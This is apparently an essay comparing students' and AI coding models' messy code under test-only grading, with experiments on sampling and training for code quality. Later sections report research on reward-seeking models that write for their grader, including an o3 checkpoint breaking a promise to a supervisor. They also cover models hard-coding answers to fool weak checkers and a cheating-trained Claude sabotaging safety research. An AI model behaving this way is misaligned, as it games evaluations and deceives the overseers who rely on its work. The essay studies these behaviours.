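Many techniques call a model several times for each task. In Self-Refine, for example, the model writes a program, criticises it and revises it. If the result is better than a single attempt, the criticism may have helped, but the model might have done just as well by starting again from scratch and keeping its best attempt.

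Kadam therefore compared each technique with a baseline called best-of-*n*:

1. The model writes *n* separate solutions to the task.
2. The system discards any that fail the example tests in the task description.
3. Pylint and two security tools check the remaining solutions, and each finding adds a weight to the solution's total.
4. The system keeps the solution with the lowest total.

If a model wrote both versions of the museum ticket function, this method would keep the clean one. Separate hidden tests then measure whether the chosen program is correct.

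The main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, with up to 16 calls per task. With four calls, Self-Refine left 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than a single attempt, depending on the model, but best-of-four left 4.2 to 5.4 fewer than Self-Refine.

The baseline has an advantage in this comparison because the tools used to choose its solutions also contribute to the issue count. Kadam therefore added measures that the baseline doesn't optimise: security tests, ratings by a language model, and cognitive complexity, a metric that penalises nesting and breaks in the flow of code. The best-of-four baseline matched or beat Self-Refine in 15 of 16 comparisons on these measures. Its results were similar against quality instructions, planning before coding, a second model acting as reviewer, and examples retrieved from style guides.

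With only one call, telling the model to write good code raised the number of maintainability issues on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, quality instructions made code much less verbose and eroded. The results may differ because the instructions did. Kadam's basic prompts already included each benchmark's quality requirement, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a second, more general instruction, whereas the instructions in SlopCodeBench listed specific habits to avoid.

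### What training added

Kadam trained the two Gemma models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate solutions that passed the tests and had no analyser findings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught them to prefer whichever of two passing solutions had fewer findings. The third method, modelled on REAL, was GRPO with a reward for passing the tests without findings.

Each trained model then wrote four solutions per task and kept the best, just like the untrained baseline. The comparison therefore shows what training adds to sampling. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

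| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Model's rating of the code (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of four | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 |
| DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 |
| GRPO, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Analyser feedback, up to four calls | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |

GRPO removed about a third of the issues that remained after best-of-four, but the rating rose by 0.03, and the difference in complexity was within the margin of error. Kadam and a colleague also rated a sample of programs without knowing which technique had produced them. Across both Gemma models, they rated the GRPO code 0.07 points higher than the baseline code, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

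According to Kadam's summary, training beat best-of-*n* only on analyser counts. That is nearly right, but on the other Gemma model, the rating was 0.17 points higher after GRPO, which was more than the margin of error.

The technique in the last row of the table comes from *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025). Over several rounds, the system sends some of the analyser's findings back to the model, which revises its code. In that paper's experiments with GPT-4o, the share of programs with convention issues fell from 84–87% to 11–33%. In Kadam's version, the feedback removed more issues than any other technique, but the resulting code got a lower rating than code from best-of-four on all four models.

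Analyser counts contain useful information. Across 440 programs, Kadam's own ratings tended to be lower for code with more maintainability issues (rank correlation −0.81). Using the analysers to choose among four solutions also raised the language model's rating of the code from 3.74 to 4.48. But when a technique works directly to remove the analyser's findings, a lower count is much weaker evidence of better code. The JetBrains Academy student who spent 35 attempts looking for missing spaces was similarly working to remove findings.

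The same applies to a quality reward based on an analyser, so developers also need to ask people or use a different instrument, as Robeyns and Aitchison did. Their result doesn't conflict with Kadam's, because their experts compared two trained models rather than a trained model with best-of-*n*. The margin of error in Kadam's human ratings is also wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

### Correctness on old and new problems

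Training with GRPO had mixed effects on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. Gemma 4 31B solved 96.1% of them in a single attempt before training and 88.3% with GRPO and best-of-four. The other Gemma model's score rose from 89.2% to 92.9%, a change within the margin of error.

HumanEval+ is old enough that the models have probably seen many of its solutions. Kadam therefore also used programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Neither model's correctness on these contests changed by more than the margin of error. The loss on HumanEval+ may come from disturbing memorised answers, or from a model that scores 96% having much more room to get worse than to improve. A loss of less than about six points on the new contests could have gone unnoticed.

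Best-of-*n* also chose wrong programs more often as the number of samples grew. With Gemma 4 31B, the HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% with one sample to 90.9% with sixteen. Kadam suggests that with more candidates, the system more often finds a minimal program that passes the visible examples and has few findings but fails the hidden tests.

### One win out of 66

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, choosing some because researchers often cite them and others because their papers reported large gains. By point estimates, 51 of them beat a single attempt on every measure of their target. Only one technique was clearly better than best-of-*n* on its main measure, while 22 were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference.

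The winner was CodeChain, which has the model build its solution from reusable parts and revise it. One win is about what chance would produce. If a technique is really equal to the baseline, a 95% interval will wrongly put it ahead about 2.5% of the time, so 66 such techniques would produce between one and two false wins on average. They would produce equally few false losses, so many of the 22 losses are probably real.

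The comparison put some techniques at a disadvantage. It measured maintainability by Pylint score, and best-of-*n* uses Pylint to choose solutions. The baseline also made an average of 4.2 calls per task, while most of the trained models made one. When Kadam used baselines with a more similar number of calls, the number of techniques that scored higher on every measure of their target rose only from 16 to 19.

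### Paying once or paying every time

Even if training adds little to sampling, it may be cheaper. A developer pays for training once, while best-of-four requires three extra calls every time someone uses the model. If training costs $400 and each call costs 0.1 cents, the extra calls cost 0.3 cents per task, and training becomes cheaper after about 133,000 tasks. A popular coding model would pass that number quickly. For comparison, Kadam paid $2,232 to train the two Gemma models with all three methods.

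For this to work, the trained model has to write better code in a single attempt. Kadam's results partly support this:

| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| DPO, one attempt | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 23.7 | 20.2 |
| Untrained, best of four | 19.2 | 20.7 |

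After GRPO, the 26B model did about as well in one attempt as the untrained model did in four. DPO brought the 31B model close to the same result, but the share of HumanEval+ problems it solved in one attempt fell from 96.1% to 80.4%. Kadam also retrained Gemma 4 31B with the REAL method, and its Pylint score in one attempt rose from 6.83 to 7.59 out of 10. Best-of-two scored 7.45, and the main best-of-*n* baseline scored 7.69.

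So training can give a model much of the benefit of sampling. But these results are all analyser scores. Kadam doesn't report complexity or ratings for the trained models at one attempt, so we don't know whether a person would find their code easier to read. The training runs were also small and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. A large company could train a model on quality for much longer, which might lead to better results or more reward hacking.

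### Do more capable models write cleaner code?

Kadam also measured the code of thirteen current models without any special technique. Here are eight of them, ordered by how many of the new contest problems they solved per attempt:

| Model | Problems solved | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 4.30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 4.34 |
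| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.8% | 22.6 | 4.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 61.9% | 22.9 | 4.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 24.3 | 4.12 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 3.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 3.55 |

Across all thirteen models, the correlation between problems solved and issues per 1,000 lines was −0.96, so the more capable models had fewer issues. The three weakest models are far behind the others, but leaving them out only weakens the correlation to about −0.93. The more capable models also had better ratings, with a correlation of 0.90.

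By contrast, an earlier study by the company Sonar, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the quality of its code. The study used Sonar's analyser, SonarQube, to check models' solutions to 4,442 Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest pass rate but 2.11 issues per passing task, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o and 1.45 for the weaker OpenCoder-8B.

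Sonar sells SonarQube, so it benefits if customers believe that passing tests isn't enough. The result could still be right, but the measure, "issues per passing task", has two problems. First, Sonar's researchers analysed the code for every task, including those the model failed, so the count may include issues from programs that didn't pass. Second, the measure doesn't adjust for program length. If one model writes 20-line programs with one issue each and another writes 60-line programs with two, the second has twice as many issues per task but a third fewer per line.

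*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared easy and hard tasks. Several models wrote longer programs for harder tasks, so the number of issues rose with difficulty while the number per line stayed the same or fell. But length doesn't fully explain Kadam's result. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.67 issues per program, and the three weaker models averaged between 1.01 and 1.31.

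Another exception to the pattern appears in *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), which tested open models in many programming languages. Qwen did well on correctness but passed linter checks less often than some of its competitors. An individual model can therefore do well on one property and less well on the other, even if the two rise together across a wide range of capability.

Kadam concludes that stronger models write cleaner code by default, but the tasks used to count maintainability issues asked for qualities such as good names or comments, so stronger models may just be better at following such instructions. Kadam's runs of FrontierCode also give reason for doubt. The models' scores, which include code quality, were roughly 8% to 15% lower than their rates of correct solutions, and the strongest models didn't lose a smaller share than the others.

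Since these are finished models, the correlation can't show what made their code cleaner. But developers have trained coding models heavily on tests. If that training inevitably made code messier, we would not expect the models that solve the most problems to have the fewest issues.

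## Where a student's incentive differs from a model's training

A student with full marks on the tests may leave messy code as it is because cleaning it up takes time, or because they don't see anything wrong with it. Neither reason obviously applies to a model in training. A model can still produce the same defects, but if the causes differ, the findings on students may not apply to models.

### Effort

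Suppose a student has written the messy ticket function and it passes all five tests. Renaming the variables and merging the duplicated branches might take ten minutes, would earn no marks, and might break something. In the Code in Place trial, fewer than 7% of the students who got no reminder asked for style feedback on their working code.

Unlike a student, a model in training has no other assignments competing for its time. Under a test-only reward, a passing program gets the same reward whether it is 100 tokens long or 300, and whether it is a first draft or has been revised four times. Effort lowers the reward only if developers penalise it, as Cursor did for Composer 2 with penalties on tokens, tool calls and turns.

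A penalty on length would have mixed effects on quality. The messy ticket function has 19 lines and the clean one has 10 (not counting the blank one), so the penalty would favour the clean one. But it would favour this version even more:

```python
def ticket_price(a, m):
    return (20 if a >= 18 else 10) - 5 * m
```

This version also passes all five tests, because Python treats `True` as 1 in a multiplication. It removes the duplication and the unused variable, but also the description, the informative names and any explanation of the numbers. A length penalty should therefore reduce duplicated and unused code, but also discourage comments and descriptive names.

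A penalty on steps puts an agent in nearly the same position as the student. Tidying working code takes extra tool calls, and a test-only reward does not increase when the code is tidier. In Cursor's formula, though, each extra step adds less to the penalty as the total grows, so tidying up at the end of a long task would add little to it.

Any model that edits code risks breaking something. If the reward is all or nothing, breaking one test loses all of it. This might be one reason why the agents in SlopCodeBench kept extending huge functions and copying code instead of reorganising it, even though they weren't penalised for effort. They may also have learned the habit from human code. Students also rarely fixed problems that required a redesign.

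### Knowledge

A student has to recognise a defect before deciding whether to fix it, and some of the students interviewed at Campinas didn't. Students may also not understand why their own program works. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, describe students who copy a template they only half understand, or change an example until it happens to work. The paper cites a study by Kennedy and Kraemer, who found that some students could produce a working program but were unsure about their own code.

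Models can often write cleaner code when asked. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 wrote much less eroded code when given specific instructions. GPT-4o removed the convention issues from most of its programs after Blyth and colleagues showed it an analyser's findings.

Vague requests don't work nearly as well. They backfired in Kadam's experiment and helped Yao and colleagues' largest model only slightly, perhaps because an older, smaller model lacked the ability. Some defects also depend on a project's plans. Claude Opus 4.8 probably knew how to send every line of a warning through the new function, but nothing in the program's output showed why a maintainer would care.

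If a model can already write clean code, a quality reward should change its code faster than a grade changes a student's. A model that writes clean code when asked probably also does so occasionally when not asked, and GRPO can reinforce those samples. After training with REAL, the largest model's programs rarely had MyPy issues, while many students on the Czech site still wrote the needless `if` and `else` after seeing the shorter form. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two results involve different defects and very different amounts of practice.

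An instruction to a model also stops having an effect when the session ends, because the model starts the next session with the same parameters as before. Someone has to repeat the instruction or train the model to behave that way by default. A student who understands why `== True` is redundant may remember it for the next assignment, although the students in the tutoring study by Wiese and colleagues didn't keep up their better habits.

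### Selection without a motive

Students can care about things the grade doesn't measure. They may want a teacher's good opinion or a programming job, or enjoy writing tidy code.

Training on tests doesn't need a motive to change a model's habits. It makes the passing answers more likely, including any features of those answers that have nothing to do with passing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this. They call any measurable property of an answer a trait, and show that one training step changes its average level by:

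```
covariance(w, trait) + average(w × change in the answer's trait score)
```

Here *w* is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. The second part is zero for a property of the code itself, because the same program is equally messy whichever version of the model writes it.

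Suppose half of a model's ticket functions are messy, where messy code has a trait score of 1 and clean code a score of 0. A training step makes each messy answer 2% more likely and each clean answer 2% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.02 − 0.5 = 0.01, so the messy share rises from 50% to 51%. If only 1% of the functions were messy, the same gap between the two values of *w* would add 0.04 percentage points, and if none were messy, it would add nothing.

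Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint in which another person suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers trained separate copies with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time.

The copies trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test, though nobody had rewarded them for agreeing with people. Presumably, training reinforced following the hints because they were right more often than the small model's own arithmetic. Estimates from the formula closely matched the measured change. Needless checks could become common in a model's code in the same way.

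An unscored property can also drift when the drift has no obvious benefit. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies models whose written reasoning becomes strange or apparently nonsensical when training rewards only checkable results. Koller proves that such training puts no limit on this drift, while training a model to imitate examples does. In the experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of reasoning tasks, where the model couldn't produce the right behaviour before this training.

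If the same is true of code, test-only training should hardly affect style on familiar exercises and affect it more on unfamiliar ones. The two before-and-after comparisons loosely fit this prediction. MyPy results changed little on ordinary algorithmic problems, while programs for unfamiliar libraries changed a lot, though for the better. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. But at least on familiar problems, REAL's quality reward didn't reduce how many the largest model solved.

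A student's code probably can't drift as far, because the student has to read it while working on it.

### Models that write for the grader

Some models do seem to take account of what will earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

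A model that adds needless checks because it expects the grader to try strange inputs is reward-seeking. A model might also add them just because programs with such checks passed more often in training, which isn't reward-seeking. The code may be the same in both cases, so reading it can't show which kind of model wrote it.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers used three choices of style that have no correct answer:

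- building a list in a single expression or in a loop
- single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

Suppose 70% of the solutions use single expressions when the grader is said to prefer them and users to prefer loops, and 30% do when the preferences are swapped. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model ignored both preferences or weighted them equally, there would be no gap. Both preferences have to be described because a model that follows users' preferences might otherwise assume that users share the grader's.

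The researchers tried this on four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of those three conflicted with each other instead, the results changed comparatively little during training. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any preference described in the documents.

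The increase was clear on short Python tasks. On a set of more realistic programming exercises, it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

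A reward-seeking model should react to a marking scheme much as a student does. If it predicts that only the tests count, it gains nothing by writing clean code, or by writing messy code unless that helps it pass. It should write more cleanly if it predicts that the grader also checks quality. Such a model might therefore do better on a quality benchmark, where it may detect that it is being graded, than in everyday work. The two JetBrains Academy students who resubmitted dozens of times likewise worked on graded issues and left the ungraded ones. However, Højmark and colleagues studied matters of taste, so their result does not measure how models treat real defects.

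Reward-seeking also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions whose training had made them cheat on tests. For the choice between single expressions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after training on checkable rewards, but didn't find the effect.

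One possible explanation is the variety of training tasks. A habit such as adding extra checks may help on one kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly all of them. The essay *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking that is very rare at first can still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

If this is right, a model trained only on short programming problems is more likely to pick up separate habits, and a commercial model trained on many kinds of work is more likely to write for the grader. Small academic experiments on code quality could then miss the behaviour that most resembles a student's. The idea still needs testing on real models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures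 make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several training setups. Other researchers could use it to study duplicated code or vague names as well as reward-seeking.

### Scale and persistence

Most students on JetBrains Academy submitted one passing solution per task. Li and colleagues' training run produced nearly 800,000 programs. At that scale, training can exploit advantages that no student would notice.

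Suppose a habit raises the chance of passing from 50% to 51%. A student who uses it in 50 programs gains half an extra pass on average, which is far too little to learn from. If half of the programs in the training run use it, the model gains about 3,900 extra passes. When a habit has a larger advantage, a model can learn it from far fewer attempts, as the small Qwen model did when it learned to follow hints from 12,800 answers per run.

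A student's habits mostly affect that student's own code, while a habit that training reinforces in a model affects the code of everyone who uses the model. The model's defects should also be more uniform than those of a class, where one student writes vague names and another copies and pastes. In FrontierCode's warning task, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently made the same mistake.

Uniform defects do more damage in total, but they are easier to find and correct. A teacher has to explain redundant comparisons to a new class every year, while a developer who corrects them in one model does so for all of that model's users. Model code can therefore improve or get worse abruptly from one version to the next, as with the drop in erosion between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

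Students keep learning after a course ends, so data from one introductory course are weak evidence about the code they will write later. A model's parameters normally stay fixed between versions, even if many maintainers complain about its code, so a test of a particular model remains reasonably good evidence about that model for as long as people use it.

### Gaming the tests

Students sometimes pass tests without solving the task. At Campinas, some compared the input with the visible test cases and printed the expected answers. A student could do the same with the museum tickets:

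```python
def ticket_price(age, is_member):
    answers = {
        (30, False): 20, (30, True): 15,
        (17, False): 10, (17, True): 5,
        (18, False): 20,
    }
    return answers[(age, is_member)]
```

This code passes all five tests but crashes for a 40-year-old. Other students guess rather than cheat, changing `>` to `>=` and back until the tests pass. They may end up with a correct program without learning why it is correct, and leftovers from failed guesses may remain in the code.

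Courses can use hidden tests to catch a lookup table of expected outputs. Limiting attempts makes guessing less attractive and was associated with better code in the study by Pettit and colleagues. Baniassad and colleagues (2021) proposed regression penalties, which lower a student's mark when a new submission does worse than an earlier one. This gives students a reason to check their code before they submit it.

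Lehtinen and colleagues propose asking students about their own programs once the tests pass. A system would analyse and run the code, then fill in question templates with what it found. For the messy ticket function, one question might be which value `x` holds on a certain line when the age is 17, and another might be whether the student can think of a better name for `temp`. The second question could draw attention to a quality defect that no test would catch. When Lehtinen and colleagues wrote the paper, they had not yet built such a system or tested whether the questions help.

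Some of these remedies don't make sense for a model. A regression penalty works because students worry about losing marks they already have. GRPO has no earlier mark to take away, and it already makes failed attempts less likely when other attempts in the group pass. Questions would change a model's habits only if its answers affected the reward, and even then the model might learn to give good explanations without writing better code.

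Stricter tests do carry over from students to models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle described several trains and labelled the ones that went east, and the model had to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains, which is enough to pass a checker that tests only whether each given train has the right label.

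Helff and colleagues checked for answers that list names instead of stating a rule by testing each answer a second time on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A list of names fails after the renaming, but a rule about red cars still works. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained on checkable rewards, sometimes gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which weren't, never did.

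The models gave 458 of the 498 lists on the harder half of the puzzles. Students probably also hard-code answers when they can't find a real solution. But more reasoning didn't help the models avoid hard-coding. GPT-5 mini gave no lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, which made the shortcut harder to spot. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to hide it. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the model produced something that looked like one.

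Those models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the weak checker began using shortcuts partway through training, and the gap between its scores on the original and renamed puzzles kept growing. That gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict checker. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it is good evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcuts.

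The shortcut spread because it earned rewards on puzzles that the model would otherwise have failed. A vague variable name earns no extra reward, so the result doesn't imply that test-only training makes code untidy. Hard-coded answers are also correctness failures, which a new input or a renaming can expose. Developers need a quality reward to discourage vague names, but a model may learn to game that too.

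### The lazy-student comparison

One forum commenter guessed that a model trained on human writing and then on tests, but not on people's preferences, might take on the style and personality of clever but lazy computer science students who are good at gaming autograders.

Models learn to write code from people, including people in a hurry, and certain habits tend to occur together in human code. Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a theory that later training mostly adjusts a human-like character the model can already imitate. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. According to the theory, it had learned to imitate the sort of person who cheats, including that person's other traits.

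If rewarding shortcuts brings out a careless character in a model, vague names, copied branches and missing comments could all become more common, even if none of them helps the code to pass. Studies of careless students would then be a good guide to the model's defects. The o3 checkpoints also support the analogy between students and models, since they increasingly adapted their style to what they predicted would score well.

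Anthropic's experiment rewarded cheating, which is strong evidence about the character of whoever does it. But a test-only reward gives full marks to tidy and careless programmers alike, so a passing program is little evidence that its author was lazy. Commercial developers also usually train their models on people's preferences. When Yao and colleagues rewarded models only for passing tests, the share of passing programs without MyPy issues didn't fall noticeably, although MyPy would miss most signs of carelessness.

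The best argument against the analogy between students and models is that the same messy function can have different causes. A student may leave it because of a deadline or a misunderstanding of `elif`. A model's tendency to write it depends on how often messy code passes the tests compared with clean code, and on how often the model wrote each kind before training. We can't infer either frequency from the number of students who leave a defect.

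In the database experiment, the largest model had almost stopped writing safe queries after test-only training. It had written them before, and they are hardly longer than unsafe ones, so neither ignorance nor laziness explains the change well. A student who knew how to write safe queries would be unlikely to abandon them almost completely just because the autograder didn't check.

Student behaviour may be a better guide to models that seek reward than to models that have simply picked up habits from their training, especially for predicting what happens when the marking scheme changes.

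| | Student | Model in training | What to expect in the model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Tidying takes time and earns no marks | Costs reward only if developers penalise length or steps | A length penalty may reduce duplication, but also comments and descriptive names |
| Knowledge | Often doesn't recognise the defect | Can often avoid it, given specific instructions | Fast improvement from a quality reward |
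| Motive | May care about a teacher, a job or the craft | Needs none, though some models learn to write for the grader | Habits that help code pass become more common; reward-seeking models adapt to the marking scheme |
| Scale | A few submissions, affecting one person's code | Up to hundreds of thousands of programs or more, affecting all users | Tiny advantages add up; defects are uniform and can change abruptly between versions |
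| Gaming | Guesses or hard-codes answers | Learns shortcuts that the checker accepts | Stricter tests stop some shortcuts but don't improve style |
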